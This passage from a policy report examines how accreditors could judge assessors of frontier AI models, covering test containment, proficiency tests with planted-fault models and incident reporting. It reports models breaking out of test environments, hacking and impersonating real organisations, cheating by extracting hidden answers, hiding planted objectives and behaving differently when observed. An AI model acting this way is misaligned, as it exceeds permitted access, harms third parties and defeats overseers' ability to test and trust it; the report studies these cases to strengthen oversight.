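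The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the approvals are independent. Several of the 30 models may be successive versions from one developer, and the assessor may have used the same test on all of them. If the test misses a type of flaw, it will miss that flaw in every model. Suppose the 30 approvals consist of five groups of six closely related models, and the models in each group are either all safe or all unsafe. The record then provides only five independent observations, and the upper bound rises to 45%. Approvals of last year's models also reveal little about more capable ones, for which *p* may be higher.

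The arithmetic also holds only if people notice every harm and trace it to the model. If they do so in only half of cases, the bound after 30 approvals doubles to 19%. If they do so in one case out of ten, the bound is 95%, so the clean record rules out almost nothing.

Some evidence suggests that people can miss harm from AI for a while. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of outside organisations during tests (described below). *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the security trade publication SC Media, notes that two of the affected organisations Anthropic reached had detected nothing until they were told.

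Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in 24% of the incidents and named the exact model and version in only 12%. Without the version, an accreditor cannot connect an incident to the assessor who approved the model. Because the list includes only reported incidents, it can't show how many went unnoticed.

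If an accreditor examines an assessor's staff and test and finds both excellent, it can reasonably expect fewer errors than the rule of three allows, but the assessor's clean record adds hardly anything to that confidence. An accreditor could also compare several assessors' results on the same model, but if they disagreed about a prospective risk, there would be no known answer to check them against.

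### Models change after the assessment

An AI model that passes a test on Monday is less certain than a cement sample to pass it again on Friday, since the developer may retrain the model, alter its safeguards or connect it to new software. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Accreditors' yearly surveillance visits are far too infrequent to keep up with such changes.

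*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends checking faster-changing things more often. Auditors could review a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would track the fastest changes, such as those to a model's configuration. Each certificate would state which version, safeguards and form of release it covers, and would become invalid if any of them changed materially.

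It is hard to decide which changes to a model are material. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it matters to readers of the accounts. For AI, Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on how much a model's capability must change before it needs certifying again. A threshold would need to be high enough that assessors aren't constantly repeating their work, but low enough that certificates don't stay in force for models that have become quite different. Accreditors therefore have no agreed rule for judging whether an assessor responded properly to an update.

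Assessors may not know that a developer has updated its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* divides audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. They verify that the model they examined is the one the company has released only at the second level and above. The paper very roughly estimates that an audit at the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes several weeks to a few months. An audit of that length could be partly outdated by the time it ends, and few developers would pay for a new one after every update.

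Shorter assessments can leave evaluators too little time to produce a reliable result. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but received four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortage of time. An accreditor observing the evaluation might have found the evaluators skilled and still had good reason to doubt the result.

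A risk can also grow while the model stays the same. Manheim and colleagues give the example of a model that can write programs but is no help to a bioterrorist, until other companies release better software for designing biological molecules and the two become dangerous together. A version number on the certificate would not reveal this change. NPR reports that evaluators also worry that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make the results a poor guide to ordinary use. An expiry date on accreditation would limit how long people rely on old findings, but assessors would still have to work out which findings had gone out of date.

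### Tests that cause harm

Testers often let a model attack a simulated network to see whether it could carry out a cyberattack. They may switch off some of its safeguards to find out what it can do, including for someone who gets round them. In 2026 several of these tests affected real organisations.

On 30 July Anthropic published the results of a search through 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests. According to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Anthropic found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, the model got into a company's database. All six runs took place in an environment operated by Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several leading developers. The instructions told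 the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar incident at Irregular a few days later, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models had also compromised outside organisations during testing at Irregular. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces all its customers' disclosures to one problem in a single test scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name for the target without realising that it matched a real internet domain. One contractor's mistake therefore affected tests for three competing developers, which is a reason for an accreditor to pay particular attention to contractors that serve many developers.

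The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident in late July. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI recorded 19 actions outside the permitted scope, two by an OpenAI model and the rest by Anthropic's. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes the most serious, in which a model invented identities and tried to influence the volunteers who maintain real software. The attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm and no escape from its test environment. According to OpenAI, AISI thought one possible cause was that it had not told the agents what they were allowed to do online. AISI noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

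More cases followed in October. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, though they reached no private data. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* reports that an agent left a security researcher's test environment and accessed one of the software company's internal tools without authorisation. The best-known incident of the year, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, began in OpenAI's own testing, so accreditation of outside assessors would not have covered it.

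After these events, an accreditor can hardly call an assessor competent without examining how it contains its tests. A tester who measures a model's hacking ability correctly but lets the model break into a third party's database has done the job badly. An accreditor might check what OpenAI plans to review in its work with outside testers: who approves internet access and lowered safeguards, how testers isolate and monitor the model, when they must stop, and whom they notify if something goes wrong.

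Cutting every test off from the internet would be the simplest precaution, but real attackers use the internet. Irregular argues that without it, some tests no longer show what a criminal could do with the model. The accreditor therefore has to judge whether the assessor balanced realism and safety reasonably in each test, and no standard yet defines what is reasonable. Time pressure makes mistakes more likely, and Irregular describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations.

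An accreditor would probably not discover poor containment by watching test runs. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and Anthropic's figures work out at about 1 in 23,500 runs. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, someone who watched 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of seeing an incident. By the rule of three, a 95% chance would require about 30,000 runs. The incidents also tended to happen late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. Searching the logs afterwards is more practical, but Irregular found this difficult too. Every log of a hacking test is full of suspicious activity, and ordinary monitoring software also flags the permitted attacks. A live demonstration for the accreditor would mean running a dangerous test again.

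Checking the assessor's records is more promising. An accreditor can ask any applicant the question raised in the SC Media commentary: if the assessor discovered a configuration error three months later, could it tell each client whether that client's tests had passed through the faulty setup? The accreditor can then ask to see the records. It could also check whether the assessor re-examines each test environment before use, as Irregular now plans to do, because a name that was fictional when the engineers chose it may since have become a real website.

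### Can an accreditor rely on procedure?

People who work in accreditation might reply that none of this is new, and that other fields deal with uncertainty by checking procedure. On this view, an accreditor needs to know whether the assessor uses documented methods, employs qualified people, avoids conflicts of interest and reports what it finds, but not how dangerous a model is. Manheim and colleagues support a version of this view for AI audits, under the heading "Audit the process, not just the product". They compare AI with pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee the whole design process because they cannot tell from the finished product alone whether it is safe. Tampering with a model's training data, for instance, may leave no visible trace in the model.

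Some procedural rules work without any knowledge of the danger. NABCB, India's accreditor for certifiers, reviews applicants' documents using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which is based on ISO/IEC 42006. Under the checklist, a certifier may not sell its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. An accreditor can enforce this rule whether the severe risks of AI turn out to be large or small. Checks on containment and on which version of a model the assessor examined are also largely procedural. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which auditors gather their own evidence, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. These auditors could detect careless safety work, departures from stated policy and the selective reporting of favourable results.

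The argument's weakness is that accreditation of this kind attests only to procedure. In announcing BSI's accreditation, UKAS accurately explained that accreditation confirms a certifier's competence, impartiality and consistent approach. But the same announcement presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe", so a reader could easily conclude that an accredited certificate shows that a company's AI is safe, even though neither UKAS nor BSI tested any models to establish that.

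The comparison with medicines also has limits. Inspectors can rely on a drug company's procedures partly because other people have measured what drugs do to patients. Pouget and Zuhdi describe how regulators' criteria for drugs and medical devices draw on clinical literature, long-established practice and measurable outcomes. This evidence shows which procedures lead to safe products. There is a little evidence of this kind for emerging AI risks, and researchers could gather more, for example by following people who use chatbots heavily. There is none for prospective risks, so an accreditor can confirm that an assessor followed its procedure but not, from experience, that the procedure works.

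More thorough procedures do not entirely remove this limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the third of its four levels as very difficult to reach today. At that level, auditors would have full access to the company and monitor it for years, but they could still miss weaknesses that nobody in the industry knows about, including weaknesses in the best current methods for making models behave as intended. Checking assessors' procedures protects against carelessness and bias, but much less against a mistake that every competent assessor would make.

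An accreditor can at least make clear in its published scope that it has verified only the assessor's competence to run a named test on a stated version of a model, in a properly contained environment. If it accredits the assessor for "biological risk", it also implies that a good result on the test means the danger is small, which it cannot confirm by reading manuals or watching the assessor work.

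## How could an accreditor test whether an AI assessor is competent?

To judge an AI assessor's competence, an accreditor can review its qualifications and procedures, watch it carry out an evaluation, ask a second team to repeat one, compare several assessors' conclusions about the same model, or set a test to which the accreditor already knows the answer. This last method, proficiency testing, gives the most direct evidence of skill because the accreditor can mark the results. Laboratories that analyse water or blood routinely take such tests. No accreditor appears to offer one for assessors of general-purpose AI yet, although researchers have built models with hidden faults that could serve as test items.

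### Reviewing records and watching the work

An accreditor can review qualifications to check whether an assessor employs people with relevant training, which for biological risks might mean virologists as well as programmers. The assessor's procedures are harder to judge because there is little agreed practice to compare them with. When NIST sought comments on draft guidance for automated tests in early 2026, it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

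The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links government bodies from nine countries and the EU, has published some guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, inspect the test questions where they can, record each change they make to a test, and check automated scoring against human judgement on a sample of answers. An accreditor could pick one of an applicant's past evaluations and ask for these records. If the applicant couldn't produce them, the accreditor would have good grounds to refuse accreditation. Complete records would be evidence that the applicant took care, but they wouldn't be enough to show that it is competent.

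The guidance leaves out four things that assessors of severe risks need: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person with a task, and the interpretation of results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

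The accreditor should also read the assessor's contracts, because they may restrict what the assessor can publish, and a review of its technical methods would miss this. METR (2026) disclosed that it needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The two organisations informally understood that the review covered only confidential information, and METR said it had changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

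Unlike an ordinary audit, an AI evaluation is mostly automated. The accreditor's expert would learn little from watching the automated runs and more from the meetings in which staff choose tasks, read the logs and discuss strange results. The expert could see, for example, whether anyone investigates when a strong model does unexpectedly badly. However, people tend to take more care when watched, and an observer trained in the same methods as the assessor may overlook the same things.

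### What makes a result good?

To check results rather than procedures, an accreditor needs to know what a good result is. *Construct validity* is the extent to which an evaluation measures the concept it claims to measure. For example, a set of virology questions may measure an AI model's textbook knowledge well but be a poor measure of how much the model could help someone make a virus.

*External validity* is the extent to which results hold outside the test. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) criticises Meta's safety tests of Llama 3 on this point. Meta measured how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content, but did not account for users who cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model further. The results were therefore a poor guide to the real risk.

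*Reproducibility* means getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. Paskov and colleagues also ask for *internal validity*, which means a result is true within the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method, such as the wording of the questions or too small a sample. NAAIMES notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations of general-purpose models to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

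Reproducibility is the easiest of these to check, but a second team can reproduce the results of a bad test. External validity is the hardest to check. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. If the test concerns a risk that hasn't materialized yet, there is also no outcome to compare the results with.

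An assessor can at least write down a *risk model*, an account of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. UK AISI reports that some outside evaluators do this, though participants in the network's discussions noted that evaluations do not always measure risk. An accreditor could require a risk model for every test of a severe risk and ask independent specialists whether each step is plausible.

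### Repeating an evaluation with equal access

The simplest way to repeat an evaluation is for a second team to run the first team's code on the same model. This can catch errors in running the test or reporting the scores. A more demanding way is to give the second team the same question and the same access but have it design its own tests. This can also expose poor test design, but it costs roughly as much as a new evaluation. The accreditor could randomly choose which evaluations to repeat, which would also give assessors a reason to be careful.

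Both teams need the same access for the comparison to be fair. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version alongside the final one. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. A second team with only the public version could reach a different conclusion because it saw less. The developer would also have to keep the exact version tested available for as long as the accreditor might want to repeat the work.

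Models also give different results from one attempt to the next. In one of the joint exercises described below, two models tried each of 79 hacking puzzles ten times. One model had mixed results across its ten attempts on 49% of the puzzles, and the other on 57%. If two assessors had each run the same model once on every puzzle, their results would often have differed by chance. A fair repeat therefore needs several attempts at each task. In this exercise, uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

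### When government institutes tested the same model

The network has run three joint exercises since 2024. In the first, which is the closest to a comparison between laboratories, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same two public question sets. NAAIMES, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), wanted to study the testing process, so it accepted that the tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

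| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics results at first differed by up to 6.5 percentage points, although each question has one correct answer and the US and Singapore teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. The three institutes then shared their code and logs and traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the text. Singapore's corrected score was within 0.2 points of the US score.

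On the reading test, the scores differed by more than nine points because the teams had chosen different methods. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning, and Singapore added four examples. The American score is probably nearer to the best the model can do. NAAIMES now advises evaluators who compare models to score all answers the same way, but to let the instructions vary if they want to find out what each model can do at its best. An accreditor that compares assessors would have to state the test's aim beforehand, or it could mistake a reasonable choice of method for incompetence.

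Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third exercise tested agents, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The network published the results of the third exercise in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in detail.

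One part of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran all the main tests, putting two agents through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and staff at the institutes then judged the logs. This part therefore compared judgements of what the agents had done rather than skill in running tests. Annotators sometimes disagreed about the same log. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some forced unclear cases into a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked them as impossible to assess.

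Two language models judged the same logs. Depending on the language, the larger one disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. The automated judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. When an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification, the annotators counted this as a failure, but some automated judges passed it. An assessor that relies on automated judges without checking them could approve behaviour that its own staff would reject.

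The other part used hacking puzzles. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia agreed on a common set-up and then varied settings such as the agent's tools and how much text it could produce. Some failures had little to do with the models' ability. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test computers in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions contained a wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A more capable model might have worked around such faults, but an assessor that did not read the logs could have underestimated the models' ability, which is more dangerous than overestimating it when the skill is hacking.

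### How a scoring choice can outweigh skill

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one scoring rule. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

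| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though the same people ran the same tests on the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. If two equally skilled assessors chose different rules, one would report an unremarkable model and the other a huge advance. A less skilled assessor that happened to use METR's rule could come closer to METR's figure than an excellent one that used a different rule.

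A model that cheats has not shown it can do the task as intended, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But someone worried about hacking might regard finding a flaw in the test as a dangerous skill. Discarding the attempts avoids this dispute, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so two assessors who word their instructions differently could get different data before they score anything.

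METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research work, based partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. Two assessors could therefore reach the same conclusion from very different numbers, or arrive at the same number for different reasons. An accreditor comparing assessors should look at their scores, their conclusions and the reasoning that connects them.

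### Agreement that chance does not explain

Two assessors who both approve nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither can recognise a dangerous model. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose assessors A and B each review the same 100 logs of an agent's behaviour and flag those they consider dangerous.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
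| **A does not flag** | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 84 = 88 logs, so their observed agreement is 0.88. If each had flagged 10 logs at random, they would both flag a given log with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

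κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 88% agreement is much weaker than it seems. If A and B had each flagged half the logs and still agreed on 88, kappa would be 0.76. The kappa in the table depends on only 16 flagged logs. If A and B had shared two more flags, with each still flagging the same number of logs, it would rise to 0.56. Dangerous behaviour is often rare, so an accreditor would need many logs, or a set with added dangerous ones, to get a stable result.

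Seah and colleagues' disagreement rates don't correct for chance agreement. In their exercise, the agents passed about 35% of tasks overall. If human and automated judges had both passed 35% of logs, they would have agreed on 54.5% by chance alone. The larger judge's disagreement rates of 15% to 36% would then correspond to kappas of 0.67 to 0.21, and the smaller judge's worst rate of 41% to a kappa of 0.10. These figures are rough, because pass rates differed between languages and the automated judges were more lenient than the human ones.

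Even a kappa of 1 would not prove that A and B were right. They could both have missed the same dangerous log among the 84 they passed, especially if the same people had trained them.

### Why laboratories rely on known values

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can buy a *reference material*, a sample in which specialists have already established the lead content within a stated margin of error. If the laboratory's result is far from the established value, something is wrong with the instrument, the method or the analyst. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends portions of one sample to many laboratories without telling them the answer. Under ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories are expected to compare their results with those of others where suitable comparisons exist.

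The organiser commonly converts each result *x* into a score, *z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*, where *X* is the known or agreed value and *σ* is the spread it considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond −3 or 3 is not. In the institutes' mathematics test, the agreed value could be 96.3%, midway between the American score and the corrected Singaporean one. With *σ* set at 1 percentage point, the British result gets −1.5 and passes, while Singapore's first result gets −6.4 and fails. With *σ* set at 4 points, Singapore's first result would get −1.6 and pass. Chemists testing for lead can base the spread on long experience and on how much error matters for health, but nobody has that experience with tests for dangerous AI capabilities.

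Hidden datasets could replace reference materials for simple tests. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests AI models on hidden datasets with common scoring, as MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports. It starts with models that handle images and text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety. An accreditor could adapt this method to test assessors as well as models. If NIST had already scored a fixed version of a model on a hidden dataset, an assessor could run the same test in a secure facility and the accreditor could compare the two scores.

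Something similar might work for chemistry. Scale AI worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) to build DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale AI executive said the company had kept the questions hidden so that models could not have seen them. An accreditor that knew a model's score on such a set could check whether an assessor can run the test properly, but not whether the test measures the danger.

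A second substitute is the average result of several respected assessors. The field is too small for this to work well. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations, told NPR that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Far fewer can assess any particular severe risk, so their average could reflect a habit or error they share.

### Models with planted faults

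The accreditor can also train a model to have a particular fault, so that it knows what the assessor should find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) shows how this might work. Anthropic researchers trained a language model to have a hidden aim of getting higher scores by exploiting errors in the *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training. They first taught the language model about a range of such errors and then trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others too, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim and not just a few habits.

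Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour in the model and its causes, without knowing the hidden aim or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model to give revealing answers and analysing its internal activity. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it did not find the aim.

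This auditing game had the essentials of a proficiency test, with a known answer and participants who did not know it. But its results can't be used to rank the teams by skill, because the team that failed also had the least access. An accreditor would have to give every applicant the same access, ideally as much as applicants get in their ordinary work. Finding a fault with the help of the training data is little evidence that an assessor could find it through a public interface.

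One model is also too few for a regular test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A language model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

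The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue. With that tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained with invented documents. The tool helped only modestly on models trained with example conversations, and that gain largely disappeared under the tougher training against confession. An accreditor could therefore make a test much easier or harder by changing how it plants the fault.

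The result of a test also depends on which fault the accreditor chooses. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of conversations from another automated auditor, Petri. With these summaries, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Across all the behaviours, the summaries slightly lowered its success rate, from 35.5% to 30.9%, so an accreditor that tested only for deference would wrongly conclude that they help overall. The agent also sometimes underused a tool that produced useful evidence, or misread its results. An accreditor should therefore treat an assessor's tools as only weak evidence of its competence.

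The accreditor would need a fairly large set of models to tell good assessors from mediocre ones if, for example, a good assessor finds 80% of planted faults, a mediocre one finds 50%, and each result is independent.

| Models in the test | Faults needed to pass | Chance that the good assessor passes | Chance that the mediocre assessor passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 17% |
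| 20 | 14 | 91% | 6% |

Twenty full audits would be far too expensive, so the accreditor would probably have to use short exercises instead, or spread the audits over several years. Some of the models should have no planted fault, because otherwise an assessor could do well by reporting many suspicions about every model, much as the agent could make ten guesses. The accreditor would also need new models, since applicants can practise on the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues released.

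Dangerous knowledge is harder to plant in a model than flattery, because nobody should train a model to make viruses just to test an assessor. The accreditor could instead teach a model a harmless skill, such as solving an invented cipher, train it to hide this skill unless the user asks in an unusual way, and see whether the assessor discovers it. This would test whether the assessor can bring out hidden skills, but not its judgement about biology.

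### Faults that nobody has thought to plant

A planted fault may be quite unlike one that arises by accident, whereas the lead in a reference sample is the same substance as the lead in a polluted river. Training a model to misbehave can leave traces that an assessor would not find in ordinary models. In AuditBench, the models trained on invented documents were the easiest to audit, which suggests that the method of planting can leave such traces. An assessor could therefore become very good at recognising planted faults without getting much better at finding faults in ordinary models.

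The accreditor can also plant only faults that someone has already imagined. In 2022, it would probably not have tested whether assessors foresaw AutoGPT, which developers' own auditors missed. A high score therefore does not establish how likely an assessor is to find a new kind of danger. Adding more models with planted faults would measure an assessor's skill with familiar faults more precisely, but not its ability to find new ones.

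An assessor's competence is also harder to test because some models recognise when they are being evaluated. METR saw substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. A model that researchers have trained to conceal one planted habit only roughly imitates a model that has learned to evade detection. An assessor might therefore pass every planted test and still report that a more capable model was safe because it had behaved well under observation.

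An accreditor can reduce the problem by having outsiders design some of the faults, including critics of the methods that most assessors use. It can avoid telling applicants what type of fault to look for, and give them credit for finding real problems that the designers did not know about. When a released model fails in a new way, the accreditor can check whether the logs of the assessors that examined it contained any sign of the failure. There would be few such cases at first, and ideally none for the most severe risks.

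## What would an accreditor need to keep up with new risks?

After testing an assessor's skill, an accreditor still has to notice when a new danger makes that test outdated. It then needs evidence of how assessors are handling the danger, and the authority to change what assessors may claim. It also has to act within days or weeks, although accreditors usually visit an assessor only once a year.

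### Access to confidential files

To check an evaluation, an accreditor needs the assessor's full file, including the instructions, logs, scoring decisions and any changes the developer asked for. Published evaluations leave most of this out. SB 315, the Illinois law on frontier developers, requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An accreditor could not tell from a summary whether the auditor had read the logs.

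Much of the file would contain the developer's secrets, so every contract between an assessor and a developer would have to let the accreditor read it. ANAB already requires a similar agreement before it observes an audit. Brundage and colleagues describe ways to give auditors secure access, which an accreditor could also use. Its staff could read files at the developer's offices or on a monitored device, or divide the sensitive material so that nobody sees all of it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest "clean teams", which companies use in mergers. Their members see confidential information but stay out of decisions in which it would give them a conflict of interest.

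Reading files in place is slower than copying them, but an accreditor with copies would hold the secrets of several competing developers, perhaps with instructions for getting round their safeguards. That would make it an obvious target for thieves. Export controls may also stop foreign nationals from seeing some of the material, which could be a problem when accreditors from other countries carry out a peer evaluation.

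The accreditor also needs its own access to models if it wants to repeat evaluations. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers often share a single connection to a new model and quickly reach its usage limit. An accreditor that used the same connection would leave them less capacity for their own tests. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should draw unfavourable conclusions if a developer refuses access without a good reason. An accreditor could similarly decline to let its name appear on any evaluation whose file it isn't allowed to read.

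### Hearing about failures early

Files contain only what the assessor recorded, so an accreditor also needs reports from people who saw something go wrong. Those people may be afraid to come forward. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. According to CNBC (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

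An accreditor would therefore need a confidential reporting channel for employees of developers and assessors, and ideally a law protecting anyone who uses it. Otherwise, confidentiality agreements might prevent the most useful reports. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers who reveal that a company has withheld important information. Payments would probably also attract some weak claims, which the accreditor would need staff to sort through.

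Assessors should have to report their own incidents, including near misses, which in aviation often give early warning of later failures. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) offers a model for organising such reports. It describes a collection of incidents from public documents, METR's own tests and private reports by companies. METR rated each incident by how far the AI agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it tried to hide this. The British government may become another source of incident reports, as its 2026 budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

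Someone at the accreditor has to read all this and check whether any current accreditation rests on an assumption that no longer holds. This work suits a small team that does not also manage relations with assessors, because staff who deal with an assessor every week may be reluctant to raise an alarm about it.

### Powers to narrow, suspend or withdraw

Narrowing an accreditation removes some activities from its scope and leaves the rest in force. This is often fairer than suspending or withdrawing the whole accreditation, since an assessor that is unprepared for a new risk may still do its other work well.

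A private accreditor's authority comes mainly from its contract with the assessor. If accreditation is voluntary, an assessor can keep selling evaluations after losing it. Technical expertise alone does not give a body authority. The UK's AISI tests the most powerful models but has no regulatory power, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an oversight body for AI auditors that could revoke their accreditation, fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

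In an emergency, the accreditor could let one senior official narrow an evaluator's accredited scope for 30 days, after which an independent panel would confirm or reverse the decision. It would need to use this power carefully because the field is so small. If the AI Office began to treat accreditation as the sign of a qualified evaluator, suspending the only accredited specialist in a risk could trigger the EU Code's exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, and nobody outside the developer might test for that risk. In that case, letting the specialist keep working under supervision might be safer than suspending it.

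### How a new risk would enter the system

OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the British AI minister, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for an update on the incident. The test was OpenAI's own, but an outside assessor could have run the same agents in a similar set-up. An accreditor could have responded in about ten weeks, as follows.

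The process starts with a *signal*, and in this case there was one before July. In May, METR published a risk report based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions, for example by breaking out of isolated test environments.

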